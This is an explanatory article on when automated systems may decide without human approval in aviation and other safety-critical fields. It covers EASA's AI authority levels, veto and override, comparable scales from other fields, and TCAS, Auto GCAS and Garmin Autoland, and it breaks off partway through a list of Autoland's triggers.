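# When an automated system may decide without approval in safety-critical operations

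## What does it mean for a system to have authority?

In operations where a wrong decision can kill, such as flying an aircraft, running a reactor or dosing a patient, an automated system has authority over a decision if it can make it without approval from another party to the operation. The subject belongs to human factors, the study of how people and machines work together. Much of its vocabulary comes from aviation, which faced the problem early. By about 1990 two new airliners, the Airbus A320 and the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, had major systems that ran without any attention from the pilots. The problem has since grown, partly because engineers now want to use software trained on data and partly because air taxis may soon carry passengers without a pilot on board.

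Suppose an aircraft is flying toward a hillside in cloud, and its equipment detects the hill. In the simplest design, an alarm sounds and the pilot has to work out what to do. The United States made such alarms compulsory on airliners in the 1970s. A more elaborate design computes a climb, shows it on a screen and waits for the pilot to press a button. In a third design, a voice announces the climb, and three seconds later the aircraft climbs unless the pilot has cancelled it. In a fourth, the aircraft climbs without waiting for the pilot, as some fighters with automatic ground collision avoidance do.

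The last three designs could use the same sensors, climb-planning software and tail motors, but the outcome can differ when the pilot does nothing. An unconscious pilot dies with the alarm or the button, while the announced climb or the immediate one takes the aircraft over the hill. If the terrain map is wrong and there is no hill, the same pilot is better off with the alarm or the button.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates civil aviation safety in the EU, defined authority in its 2024 *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* as the "ability to make decisions without the need for approval from another member" of the operation. Under this definition, equipment has authority over a climb if it can start the climb without approval, but not if it must propose the climb and wait, however good its proposal.

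### Authority to do what, and without asking whom?

A system has authority over particular decisions, so a claim that it has authority is incomplete unless it specifies which ones. In an example from EASA, a pilot and a learned system share control of an aircraft during descent. The system manages speed, using the throttle and airbrakes, but has no authority over attitude (the angle at which the aircraft sits in the air). The pilot manages attitude and trim, and leaves the throttle alone.

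The division of tasks can also change during a flight. A system in charge of altitude might control the flaps, ailerons and thrust during the initial climb, but only the speed during cruise. In EASA's terms, a system's allocation scheme is the full list of tasks it could be given, and its allocation pattern is the set of tasks it has at a given moment. A task can pass between the person and the system, but it cannot belong to both at once.

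We also need to say in relation to whom a system has authority. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong imagines an air taxi over a dense city. A thunderstorm blocks its planned route, communications are getting worse, and another aircraft enters the same corridor. Does the software on board choose the new route, or does a remote operator or air traffic control? The software might be able to change course without asking the operator but still need a clearance from the controller. It would then have authority over the route in relation to the operator but not the controller. The other party can also be a machine. If a second computer must accept each command before it reaches the controls, the first computer lacks authority in relation to the second, whether or not anyone is on board.

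Authority is easily confused with autonomy and control authority. "Autonomy" is often used as a synonym for authority, but EASA reserves it for a system that can modify its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention. An aircraft that climbs without approval to avoid a hill is doing what its designers intended, so it has authority over the climb but no autonomy in EASA's sense. Flight engineers use "control authority" to mean how far or how strongly a system can move a control. An autopilot that can move a tail surface by only a couple of degrees has little control authority, even if it needs no approval to make those movements. Another autopilot could be able to move the same surface through its full range but need a pilot to press a button first.

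### Ability, permission, responsibility and control

In EASA's definition, "ability" means only that nothing requires the system to wait for approval. In the ordinary sense, ability is having the means and skill to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out, and it includes resources such as time. The equipment that proposes a climb and waits may have plenty of ability in this ordinary sense but no authority. Authority without ability is more dangerous. For example, a car that steers by lane markings keeps its authority to steer when snow covers the markings, unless its designers arranged for it to hand over control.

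People can also hold authority beyond their ability. In HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, engineers built a car that could take over in an emergency because the driver would react too slowly. They still let the driver override the manoeuvre, knowing that this authority exceeded the driver's ability, because the law at the time required that a driver could always override.

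Legal permission comes from outside the operation. A regulator that certified a design last year takes no part in tonight's flight, so a system with authority does not become one that needs approval just because it was certified. Yi distinguishes a system that can make a decision from one that has the right to make it, but uses "authority" for the legal and operational permission itself, which differs from EASA's sense. A system can have either permission or authority without the other. If a regulator has approved delivery drones for fixed routes, and a software update then lets them reroute around bad weather without asking, the drones have authority without permission. An airline might instead have permission to let software choose a diversion airport but still require the captain to confirm every choice.

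A person who is responsible takes on a duty before an event, and others hold that person to account afterwards. Yi points out that a person can be formally responsible without having the time, the information or the technical means to affect the outcome. For example, a supervisor with twenty drones might learn about a change of course from the log, after the collision. EASA keeps the end user (the pilot, controller or other person working with the system) accountable even when the system holds part of the authority, provided the user can oversee it fully and intervene at any time. That is reasonable as long as the user really can intervene, which a design document cannot guarantee. Legal liability for the harm is a separate question.

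Control means perceiving the situation, choosing an action, carrying it out, and perceiving the result. A person or machine can have the ability and authority to do this without doing it. During a handover, for example, the driver may believe that the car is steering while the car's software has registered the driver as steering, so nobody steers. If both steer, their inputs conflict, which is unpleasant but easier to resolve. To avoid leaving nobody in control, the HAVEit engineers had the automation keep control until there was physical evidence that the driver had taken it, such as hands on the wheel together with force on the wheel or a pedal. If the driver never responded, the car brought itself to a safe stop.

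There is a sensible rule for fitting these together, and it has the form of an inequality:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People and systems should be responsible only for what they have the authority to decide, and should have authority only over what they can decide well. Control should go to whichever person or system has enough authority and ability. A supervisor who is responsible for drones that reroute themselves breaks the first part of this rule, and a car that relies on lane markings it cannot detect breaks the second. The rule is mainly for designers and lawmakers, because they divide authority and responsibility long before a trip begins. It is hard to satisfy all the time because ability changes from minute to minute, with fog, fatigue or a dirty camera, while legal duties stay the same.

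It therefore matters who may change the division of control. In HAVEit, the driver could freely choose more or less automation, while the car could usually only suggest a change. The car could take more control on its own only when an emergency called for braking or when the driver had ignored a series of escalating alarms.

### Prior approval, veto and override

Under prior approval, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to accept it. Aviation's older name for this is management by consent. When the A320 was new, it would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enabled it. This keeps pilots aware of what the aircraft is about to do and gives them a chance to object. But the consent has to be informed. If a pilot has pressed "accept" two hundred times without reading the proposal, the software is in practice making the decisions, even though the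 pilot formally has the authority.

Under management by exception, the system carries out everything the task requires unless a person objects. For example, an airliner's flight management system follows the programmed route until the pilots enter a change, often at the request of air traffic control. Airline pilots strongly prefer management by consent, in which the system acts only after they approve, mainly because they want to stay in control. Their preference shifts toward management by exception when time is short, the workload is high or the task is less critical.

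"Exception" covers two arrangements that can differ greatly in an emergency. With a veto, the system announces an action and carries it out unless a person stops it in time. With an override, the system has already begun acting, and a person can stop or reverse the action.

A system subject to a veto still has authority, within the limit the veto sets, because its action does not depend on anyone's approval. If the system announces "climbing in three seconds" and the pilot stays quiet, the aircraft climbs whether the pilot agrees, is unconscious, or is busy with a different alarm. The pilot's silence therefore does not show approval. How much protection the veto gives depends on the length of the delay. Ten minutes' notice to an attentive crew comes close to prior approval. Half a second is too short for a useful veto, so the crew must rely on an override, if they have one.

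A person who can override a system has authority over whether its action continues, but the system still has authority over the original decision to act. An override only helps if stopping the action still makes a difference. A pilot can level off from an unnecessary climb, but cannot restore fuel that a system has dumped. The designers of the MD-11 therefore did not fully automate any task that would irreversibly affect the aircraft's ability to complete its flight, though they let the aircraft reconfigure most of its electrical, hydraulic and other subsystems after a failure and inform the crew afterwards.

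Yi similarly proposes that regulators and operators sort decisions into those that software may make, those that need human confirmation, and emergency decisions that software may make alone and people review afterwards. Such a review can lead to changes in the next flight, but it is not approval, because the aircraft has already acted.

### Four functions that a system can take over

A decision has parts, and a machine can do some of them without doing the others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the division that EASA now uses. It has four functions, and designers can automate each to a low or a high degree:

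- *Acquiring information*: sensing and registering data. Near the hillside, this is the measurement of position and height.
- *Analysing information*: drawing inferences from the data, here the projection that the present path meets the ground in twenty seconds.
- *Choosing*: selecting among alternatives, such as a climb or a turn.
- *Acting*: carrying out the choice by moving the tail surface and adding thrust.

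The alarm in the hillside example automates information acquisition and analysis, leaving the pilot to choose and act. An autopilot that flies a climb the pilot has selected automates the action but not the choice. So a system can do a great deal of physical work without having authority over whether to do it. A system has authority when its choices take effect without anyone's approval. EASA's scale of AI levels grades how much of this choosing a system may do and how closely a person monitors it.

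The four functions also show a weakness in defining authority by approval. EASA counts a system as supporting a human decision even if it presents only some of the possible options. If the screen offers a pilot a climb and a left turn when a right turn would be safest, the pilot still approves the final choice and so holds the authority under this definition. But the software has already eliminated the best option without the pilot's approval. A person who approves every action has therefore not necessarily shaped every decision, particularly when there are only seconds to look at the screen.

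Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human activity and does not simply replace part of it. For example, a pilot who used to choose the climb now has to watch for bad choices by the system, which takes a different kind of attention.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

The distinctions so far don't depend on how the software came to behave as it does. In a rule-based system, engineers write the behaviour down. A rule for the hillside might be to climb if the projected path comes within 100 metres of the ground in the next ten seconds. Another engineer can read that rule, disagree with the 100 metres, and test what happens at 99 and 101.

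A learned system's behaviour comes from training. The most common method, supervised learning, uses examples labelled with the right answer, such as a large set of pictures taken from aircraft, each marked "terrain ahead" or "clear". The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It produces an output for each picture, a loss function measures how far that output is from the label, and the learning algorithm adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds the model may recognise hills very well, but nobody wrote a rule for recognising them, and the numbers are not readable as a rule.

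EASA singles out this opacity as a reason learned models are harder to verify than rule-based software. A trained model with fixed numbers will typically give the same output whenever it receives the same input, but it is hard to know what it will do with an input that nobody tried, such as a snow-covered ridge at dusk when the training pictures showed green hills at noon. Engineers call good performance on unseen data generalisation, and they have to gather evidence for it because they cannot establish it by reading the code.

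A system's authority doesn't depend on whether it is rule-based or learned. A simple rule that triggers a climb without approval has complete authority, while a neural network that only highlights terrain on a display has none. How engineers built the system does affect how much evidence is needed before giving it authority, as does whether a learned system is still learning. In offline learning, developers freeze the model at the end of development, so the function that flies is the one they tested. In online learning, the model keeps adjusting its parameters during operation, so a permission based on last month's tests applies to a function that has since changed. EASA's guidance covers only models that are already frozen when approved.

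## How do published scales grade a system's authority?

The oldest scale still in wide use comes from research on underwater machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a person could operate a distant vehicle's arms and sensors with help from a computer. They favoured modest computer aid and wanted people to keep the higher-level planning and decisions, since nobody yet knew how to build a machine that could do such work alone. To describe the possible divisions of labour, they listed ten levels:

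| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the person has decided | Make the whole decision |
| 2 | Works out the options | Choose among them |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | Ignore the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Do it or not |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Give or refuse prior approval |
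| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in plenty of time for the person to stop it | Veto |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards | Read the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | Ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports only if it decides to | Wait to hear |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | Wait to hear |

The computer can first act without approval at level 6, where it goes ahead unless a person objects, whereas level 5 requires the person's approval. From level 7, the person has no say beforehand. Levels 7, 8 and 9 give the computer the same authority over the action and differ only in what the person learns about it.

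The scale does not account for overrides. A person who reads the report at level 7 might be able to reverse the action, or it might be too late, as when fuel has already left the tanks. The scale also defines the veto loosely. When Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the scale in 2000, they changed "plenty of time" to stop the computer to a "restricted time" to veto it. Level 6 therefore does not specify how much notice the person gets, and so how useful the veto is.

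### EASA's levels from 1A to 3B

EASA's scale applies only to systems that contain a learned model. EASA set it out in March 2024, in Issue 02 of its guidance on machine learning, the same document that defines authority. Its right-hand column grades the authority of the person, not of the system:

| AI level | What the system does | End user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports acquiring and analysing information | Full |
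| 1B, human assistance | Supports decision-making | Full |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Directed decisions and automatic action | Full |
| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decisions and action | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decisions and action | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decisions and action | Not applicable |

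The words "directed", "supervised", "safeguarded" and "non-supervised" describe what the end user is able to do about the system's decisions:

- *Directed*: the user can actively monitor the system, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action.
- *Supervised*: the user can still monitor the system and intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions in "relative independence". The two share an understanding of the situation.
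- *Safeguarded*: the user oversees the operation and can override selected decisions and actions, after an alert, when safety or security requires it.
- *Non-supervised*: no end user takes part, so nobody can override the system.

### Where one level ends and the next begins

A system that improves the information shown to the user is at 1A. It reaches 1B when it helps the user choose a course of action, even if there are only two options, such as accepting a suggestion or correcting it.

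On EASA's scale, a system moves from Level 1B to Level 2A when it decides and acts automatically rather than supporting a decision. But EASA also assigns 2A to systems that carry out what the user has decided, such as an assistant that configures the aircraft for an approach. Elsewhere, it allows automatic execution at Level 1 and says such execution is irrelevant to the classification. A developer could therefore argue for either level when software carries out a pilot's decision.

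At 2B, unlike 2A, the system takes over some authority to decide, shares an understanding of the situation with the user, and can redistribute tasks with the user in real time. At 2A, the designers fix the division of tasks in advance. Only the first of these features concerns authority. The other two concern teamwork, and a system could have a lot of authority but work poorly with its user.

A system moves to 3A when the user can no longer intervene in every decision or action, only in those where safety requires it. Under a provisional rule in Issue 02, the system is at 3A if the operation has an end user and at 3B if it does not.

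EASA assigns each system a single level for the whole flight, based on the most that the system can do. An ordinary automation scale could give the same equipment one level in the climb and another in the cruise. EASA keeps the level fixed because it helps determine which objectives the developer must meet before the aircraft enters service. If a system decides alone for only thirty seconds of each flight, the developer must still produce evidence for that period.

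Applied to every small function, this rule would put almost every system at the top of the scale, since most systems contain some function that nobody supervises. EASA therefore tells developers to classify the high-level tasks that the user and the system share, not each small function. Developers also leave out tasks that the person does alone and tasks that belong to components without a learned model.

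When in doubt about the level, the developer should assume the higher one. Too high a level means some unnecessary work for the developer, but too low a level puts passengers at risk because the system enters service with less evidence than its authority calls for.

### Classifying a radio aid, a co-pilot and a drone fleet

In one of EASA's examples of how the rules work, software recognises a radio frequency in an air traffic controller's speech and suggests it to the pilot, who checks it before tuning the radio.

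1. The software does more than present information, because it proposes a particular frequency. That takes it past 1A.
2. The proposal has no effect until the pilot accepts it, so the software supports the decision without making it.
3. The level is 1B, and the pilot has full authority.

EASA keeps this classification even if the software enters the frequency into the radio once the pilot accepts it, though the agency would assess that version differently. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the change would raise the software to level 5, which still requires prior approval. EASA also notes a risk of complacency and over-reliance, in which case the pilot would accept frequencies without checking them.

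Proxima is a hypothetical virtual co-pilot that EASA's advisers devised as an example because they had no compelling Level 2 system outside research. It would help a single pilot fly a large airliner. In their scenario, the autopilot fails during the descent into Frankfurt and the pilot must fly by hand. Proxima can take on tasks such as navigation entries, radio calls and lowering the landing gear, and it monitors the pilot for signs of overload.

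1. Proxima implements actions itself, so it is above Level 1.
2. It makes some decisions, talks with the pilot in ordinary language, and adjusts the division of tasks as the situation changes. That takes it past 2A.
3. The pilot can oversee and override what it does, so it stays below 3A.
4. The level is 2B, and the pilot has partial authority.

The third step depends on the pilot being conscious. But Proxima is also supposed to detect incapacitation and adapt its support, and an unconscious pilot cannot oversee or override it. If the designers meant Proxima to continue the flight and land in that case, the rule about highest capability would seem to require Level 3.

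In the drone example, one operator supervises a fleet and can end the flight of a particular drone after an alert.

1. The drones decide and act without approval, so they are above Level 1.
2. The operator cannot intervene in every decision of every drone, which rules out both 2A and 2B.
3. There is still an operator, which rules out 3B.
4. The level is 3A, and the operator's authority is limited, upon alerting.

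"Upon alerting" means the operator can use this authority only if something detects the problem and raises the alarm. A drone that is badly lost but detects nothing unusual would fly on as if it were at 3B.

Boeing's experimental taxiing system, which EASA also discusses, fits the scale less neatly than these examples. It listens to the controller's instructions, plans a route across the airport and, once the crew has confirmed the route, drives the aircraft along it. The crew can override it at any time, except when it reads the controller's instructions back over the radio, which it does without the crew's approval. Readbacks let the controller catch a misunderstanding before the aircraft moves.

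According to the published analysis of this design, the automatic readback transfers some authority from the crew to the machine, which would make the system 2B. The analysis still argues for 2A, because a system belongs at the level it matches most closely and one or a few higher-level features should not raise it. This contradicts EASA's rule that the highest level applies, and its advice on cases of doubt. The analysis leaves the final classification of any particular system to discussion between the applicant and the regulator. That is realistic, but two similar systems could end up at different levels.

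### Does a pilot who can override keep full authority?

In the table, the user has full authority at 2A, but EASA's example of a 2A decision is whether to land. At decision height, where the crew must either continue the approach or climb away, the system can choose to proceed with an automatic landing. The pilot may still go around, but the system does not need the pilot's approval first. By EASA's definition, the system therefore has authority over the landing.

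The two could be reconciled if both members can have authority over the same event, but this reading fits only the definition well, not the rest of the guidance. Under it, the pilot needs no permission from the system to go around, and the system needs none from the pilot to continue. "Full authority" would then mean only that the machine can never block the person. However, EASA describes Level 2 as a partial release of authority to the system, and the taxiing analysis treats the unapproved readback as a loss of crew authority. If an unapproved readback reduces the crew's authority, an unapproved landing presumably does too.

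The pilot can still stop the landing, and here that power is very useful. From a decision height of 200 feet, an aircraft descending at 700 feet per minute takes about 17 seconds to reach the ground. Pilots train for going around, and an attentive crew has already been looking for the runway. The power to override a braking command half a second before a collision would be much less useful, although a design document might describe both as "overridable at any time".

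The pilot's power to override the system is not enough to justify calling the pilot's authority "full", because the system still makes the initial choice. If the pilot fainted at 250 feet, a system that needed approval would not choose to land, but EASA's 2A system could.

Level 2A therefore includes systems that differ in authority. An assistant that configures the aircraft after the pilot has decided to land has no authority over the landing, while a system that chooses to land does. The table gives the pilot full authority in both cases. Sheridan and Verplank's scale places the first system at level 1 and the second at level 6 or above.

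### What EASA changed in 2026

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the guidance in June and invited comments until 12 August. Its main change to the levels is to cover Level 3, the highest. Issue 02 lists Levels 3A and 3B in its table but gives developers no guidance on how to meet them. The proposed issue describes Level 3 operations in which the end user is "either remotely present, or not present". It also extends the framework to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which works with explicit logic and knowledge.

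EASA (2026) also listed a new lowest level in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September. Level 0, the first of four broad levels, is for "non-decisional information automation". A Level 0 system acquires and analyses information without interacting directly with an end user and without any link to decision-making. In Issue 02, support for acquiring and analysing information had started at Level 1A. EASA attributes the four levels to its AI roadmap, although Issue 02 had counted three levels there. It does not expressly attribute them to Proposed Issue 03.

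Level 0 has no bearing on authority because a Level 0 system makes no decisions. The conference paper describes Level 2 as automatic decisions or actions "under human oversight". That wording leaves unclear who has authority over a landing at 2A. But the paper adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. For the automatic landing, that question is more useful than whether the pilot has full authority.

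### Scales for cars, medicine, spacecraft and software

Scales in other fields place their boundaries differently, so a "Level 3" in one field tells you little about a "Level 3" in another.

The best-known scale is SAE J3016, a driving automation standard from the engineering society SAE International. It runs from Level 0, where the driver does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person could. At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the car drives itself within its operational domain (the declared conditions in which it is meant to work), but the driver must take over when alerted. At Level 4 the driver does not have to take over inside that domain, because the car can reach a safe state, such as a controlled stop, by itself.

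The J3016 levels mainly grade who has to watch the road and who has to cope when something goes wrong. They don't measure which actions need the driver's approval, and even a Level 1 car can adjust its speed without it. The levels help a driver judge whether it is safe to read a book, but they are less useful for finding out which decisions the car makes alone.

The American Medical Association divides autonomous medical AI into three grades. At grade I, the software draws a conclusion and offers options, but a clinician must act to carry any of them out. At grade II, it starts the diagnosis or treatment and alerts the clinician, who can override it. At grade III, it starts the treatment, and a clinician who disagrees must take the initiative to contest it. Although all three grades are called autonomous, only grades II and III involve authority in the sense used here, because grade I requires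 prior approval.

European space standards define four levels of spacecraft autonomy, E1 to E4. At E1, people on the ground control the mission, and the spacecraft acts alone only to keep itself safe. At E2, it carries out a schedule prepared on the ground. At E3, it adapts its operations to events on board, and at E4 it receives goals and works out how to achieve them. Even E1 gives the spacecraft some authority, because its battery may start to fail while it is out of radio contact. An E2 spacecraft can operate for days without contact and still have little authority over its mission, because people approved its schedule in advance.

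Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, come closest to grading authority itself. Their survey covers software that finds and repairs faults in online services. They grade each system by the strongest behaviour it performs "without a new human decision":

- *L0* scores or ranks the data that people supply.
- *L1* retrieves, explains and recommends, while a person carries out every action.
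- *L2* chooses its own diagnostic queries but can change nothing.
- *L3* prepares a limited action, or executes it after explicit approval.
- *L4* detects faults, investigates them and executes reversible actions of kinds that people have approved in advance.

Only systems at L4 and above may change the service on their own, because an L3 system must wait for approval. Approving a kind of action in advance is different from approving each action. For example, if an engineer has agreed that the software may restart failed servers, the software still decides whether a particular server has failed.

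Zhao and colleagues graded each system on what it did in its evaluation, not on what its makers intended. Of 22 systems built on language models, 14 only gave advice, six investigated but couldn't change anything, and two could make changes. Neither of those two had been through a controlled trial in a live service. One was evaluated in a user study and the other in interactive simulated environments. Software that can only read data stays at L2, however well it diagnoses faults.

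### Do levels mislead designers?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have studied automation in nuclear control rooms, argued in a 2018 paper that researchers should consider no longer basing design advice on levels of automation. They doubted that the levels had given designers much they could use. A control room contains many automated functions, each with its own timing, displays and ways of failing, and a single number leaves most of this out.

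Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe made a related criticism of the driving levels in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020). Numbering the levels makes full automation seem the natural goal. It also draws attention to the split between driver and car, and away from the other things the car relies on, such as well-kept roads, good maps and people working out of sight. A car that needs no driver in one sunny suburb may have a high level and still be of no use in the next town.

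Treating levels of authority as a ladder is particularly unhelpful because a higher level does not make a design better. An engineer who sets out to build "a 3A system" has chosen how much a person may intervene before asking whether the system decides well enough to justify that choice. Level 1B could be best for a decision that can wait ten minutes and is hard to reverse.

The main defence of levels is that regulators and companies need a common reference. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of software agents, cites J3016 as evidence that a scale can be the basis for both regulation and industry practice in a safety-critical field. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts J3016's driving levels to computer systems, where returning to an earlier stable state replaces a car's safe stop. It also makes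 the level depend on what is at stake, which EASA's scale does not. At its Level 3, software may carry out actions of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision, but not highly critical ones until Level 4.

EASA describes its scale as "merely" a generic and consistent reference for all fields of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, EASA explains that it classifies AI systems by their level of authority, then uses safety impact as an additional criterion to adjust what the developer must show. Used this way, the levels help an agency that receives proposals for radio aids, co-pilots and drone fleets decide how closely to examine each one. A rough scale that everyone shares is better for this purpose than a precise one that every company defines for itself.

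The critics are right about design, though, and the two uses are compatible as long as nobody treats the level as a specification. A designer needs a list of the system's decisions that states, for each one, whether the system must wait for approval, how long a person has to veto it, and whether an override would still help. Whether the regulator settles on 2A or 2B for Boeing's taxiing system, such a list would show that the radio readback is the only step the crew doesn't approve and can't override.

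## Which aircraft systems already decide without asking the crew?

Some aircraft already carry systems that change the flight path without anyone's approval. Three of them deal with different dangers: hitting another aircraft, hitting the ground, and having nobody in the cockpit fit to fly. All three follow rules written by engineers, not learned from data. They choose an action themselves, unlike flight-envelope protection, which only stops a pilot from commanding certain dangerous manoeuvres.

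### How TCAS computes an order to climb or descend

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) is a backup for air traffic control. The US Congress made it compulsory on airliners after a collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986, and most of the world's airliners now carry it. About once a second, it sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft. The delay before each reply gives the other aircraft's distance, and the reply contains its altitude. TCAS measures direction only roughly, so it orders climbs and descents but never turns.

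To judge how urgent an encounter is, TCAS estimates the time left before the two aircraft are closest:

time left = (r − D²/r) ÷ c

Here r is the distance between the aircraft, c is their closing speed, and D is a fixed distance, about 1.1 nautical miles at high altitude. The D term hardly matters for two airliners meeting head-on. At 450 knots each, they close a quarter of a nautical mile every second, so they have about 35 seconds left when they are nine nautical miles apart. The D term is meant for aircraft that drift together slowly. If they are 1.2 nautical miles apart and closing at 36 knots, dividing distance by speed gives two minutes, but the formula gives 19 seconds.

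At high altitude, TCAS issues an order about 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, if they are also close in altitude or soon will be. Lower down, where aircraft fly more slowly and closer together, the threshold falls to as little as 15 seconds. About 10 to 15 seconds before an order, a voice says "Traffic, traffic" so that the crew can look for the other aircraft.

TCAS then projects both a climb and a descent. It assumes that the pilot reacts after five seconds and gently brings the aircraft to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. With 35 seconds left, this moves the aircraft about 700 feet up or down by the closest point, and each further second of delay reduces that by 25 feet. TCAS picks the direction that leaves the larger gap, but favors directions that don't cross the other aircraft's altitude. It then picks the gentlest order that leaves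 enough room, which may be only to level off.

If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one climbs and the other descends. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. TCAS keeps recalculating and can call for a faster climb or reverse its instruction if the other aircraft maneuvers unexpectedly.

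### Who flies the order?

On most aircraft, TCAS has no connection to the flight controls. A voice says "Climb, climb", a display shows which vertical speeds are safe, and the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. Keeping TCAS separate from the flight controls made it easier to add to existing aircraft, which had many different autopilots. It also lets a pilot reject an order because of something TCAS can't detect, such as an aircraft without a transponder.

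The pilot has the final decision, but in practice TCAS chooses the maneuver and the pilot carries it out. The rules require the pilot to follow its order promptly, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

Pilots sometimes respond to TCAS orders late, too hard or in the wrong direction, so Airbus linked TCAS to the autopilot. EASA certified the link on the A380 in 2009, and Airbus later extended it to other types. If the autopilot is on when an order arrives, it stays on and flies the vertical speed that TCAS commands. If it is off, the display guides the pilot through the same manoeuvre. Once the danger has passed, the autopilot returns toward the altitude the crew had selected.

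When the link and the autopilot are on, the aircraft flies the manoeuvre without approval from the crew or the controller. The crew can override it by pressing the disconnect button on the sidestick and flying by hand. They have perhaps 15 to 35 seconds in which an override could make a difference. That is enough time for an attentive crew, but a pilot who overrides a correct order may cause a collision.

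It is hard to count the collisions that TCAS has prevented, because most aircraft that receive an order would have missed each other anyway. No two airliners are known to have collided when both crews followed coordinated orders. TCAS cannot help a crew avoid an aircraft whose transponder is not transmitting. In 2006, an airliner over the Amazon hit a business jet whose transponder had stopped transmitting, and all 154 people on the airliner died.

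TCAS also gives no orders within about 1,000 feet of the ground, where a sudden descent would be dangerous and close traffic is normal. In January 2025, an airliner approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport was too low to receive an order, though it received a traffic alert about 20 seconds before it collided with an Army helicopter. The collision killed 67 people.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

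The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed it over several decades, and the Air Force began using it in 2014. Until then, flying a working aircraft into the ground had caused about a quarter of F-16 losses and three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. Typically the pilot had fainted in a hard turn, become disoriented, or concentrated on a target for too long.

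The system runs the same calculation continuously:

1. It takes the aircraft's position, speed and attitude from the navigation equipment.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) right now.
3. It looks up the terrain along and around that path in a stored digital map.
4. If the predicted path would pass too close to the terrain, the aircraft flies the recovery. Otherwise, it does nothing.

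The trigger depends on the recovery path, not the aircraft's height, so a pilot can fly fast and low along a valley without setting off the system as long as a pull-up would still work.

A simplified calculation shows how little time there is. At constant speed V, an upright aircraft in a dive at angle θ that pulls n times the force of gravity loses this much height before it is level:

height lost = (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos θ)/(n − 1)]

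Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and ln is the natural logarithm. For a 45-degree dive at 500 knots and a 5 g pull, the formula gives about 1,600 feet. The aircraft loses another 600 feet for every second it keeps diving before the pull, so a pilot who took two seconds to read and accept a proposal would need 1,200 feet more than the automatic system. The designers would have to either ask for approval much earlier, when most pilots would have recovered anyway, or accept that some approvals would come too late.

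The designers ranked three rules: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Collision avoidance comes last for two reasons. A recovery triggered by a bad navigation fix could itself cause a crash, so the system is meant not to intervene when its data are unreliable. Fighter pilots also dive at the ground as part of their job, and they would turn the system off if it often interrupted them. It therefore waits until the last second or two, when nearly any conscious pilot would already be pulling up. As a result, it will miss some crashes that a system that intervened more readily would have prevented.

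In the last few seconds before an automatic recovery, two chevrons on the pilot's display move toward each other, and the recovery begins when they meet. The pilot can pull up earlier, or hold down a paddle switch on the control stick to override the system. The pilot regains control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona fainted in a hard turn at about 17,000 feet. The F-16 rolled into a steep dive and went supersonic while the instructor, in another aircraft, radioed the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive below 9,000 feet, and the student woke up during the recovery.

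By the early 2020s, Lockheed Martin had publicly counted 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved by the system. The total is probably higher now. These saves are easier to believe than a count of near misses would be, because the system acts only when the aircraft has almost lost its last chance to recover, though a few of the pilots might still have pulled up in time.

### How Garmin's Autoland takes over a flight

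Emergency Autoland, a system from the avionics company Garmin, lands an aircraft when its pilot cannot. According to the aviation news service The Air Current, the system was inspired by an accident in October 1999. A Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew on for nearly four hours with unresponsive pilots before crashing in South Dakota, and the golfer Payne Stewart and five others died. Garmin began flight tests in 2014, and the first aircraft with the system won US certification in 2020.

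Other manufacturers had already automated the descent. *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), by the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, describes a system on the Airbus A350 that alerts the crew to a loss of pressure and starts a rapid descent if they don't react within 15 seconds. The delay lets the crew veto the descent. The descent brings everyone on board down to breathable air, but someone still has to land the aircraft.

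Autoland can start in four ways:

- *The button*: a pilot or passenger presses a guarded button.
- *Inactivity*: on one King Air version, a message appears after 20 minutes in which nobody has touched the Garmin controls. King Air Magazine reports that the message turns amber with a chime a minute later, and that Autoland starts after another 30 seconds.
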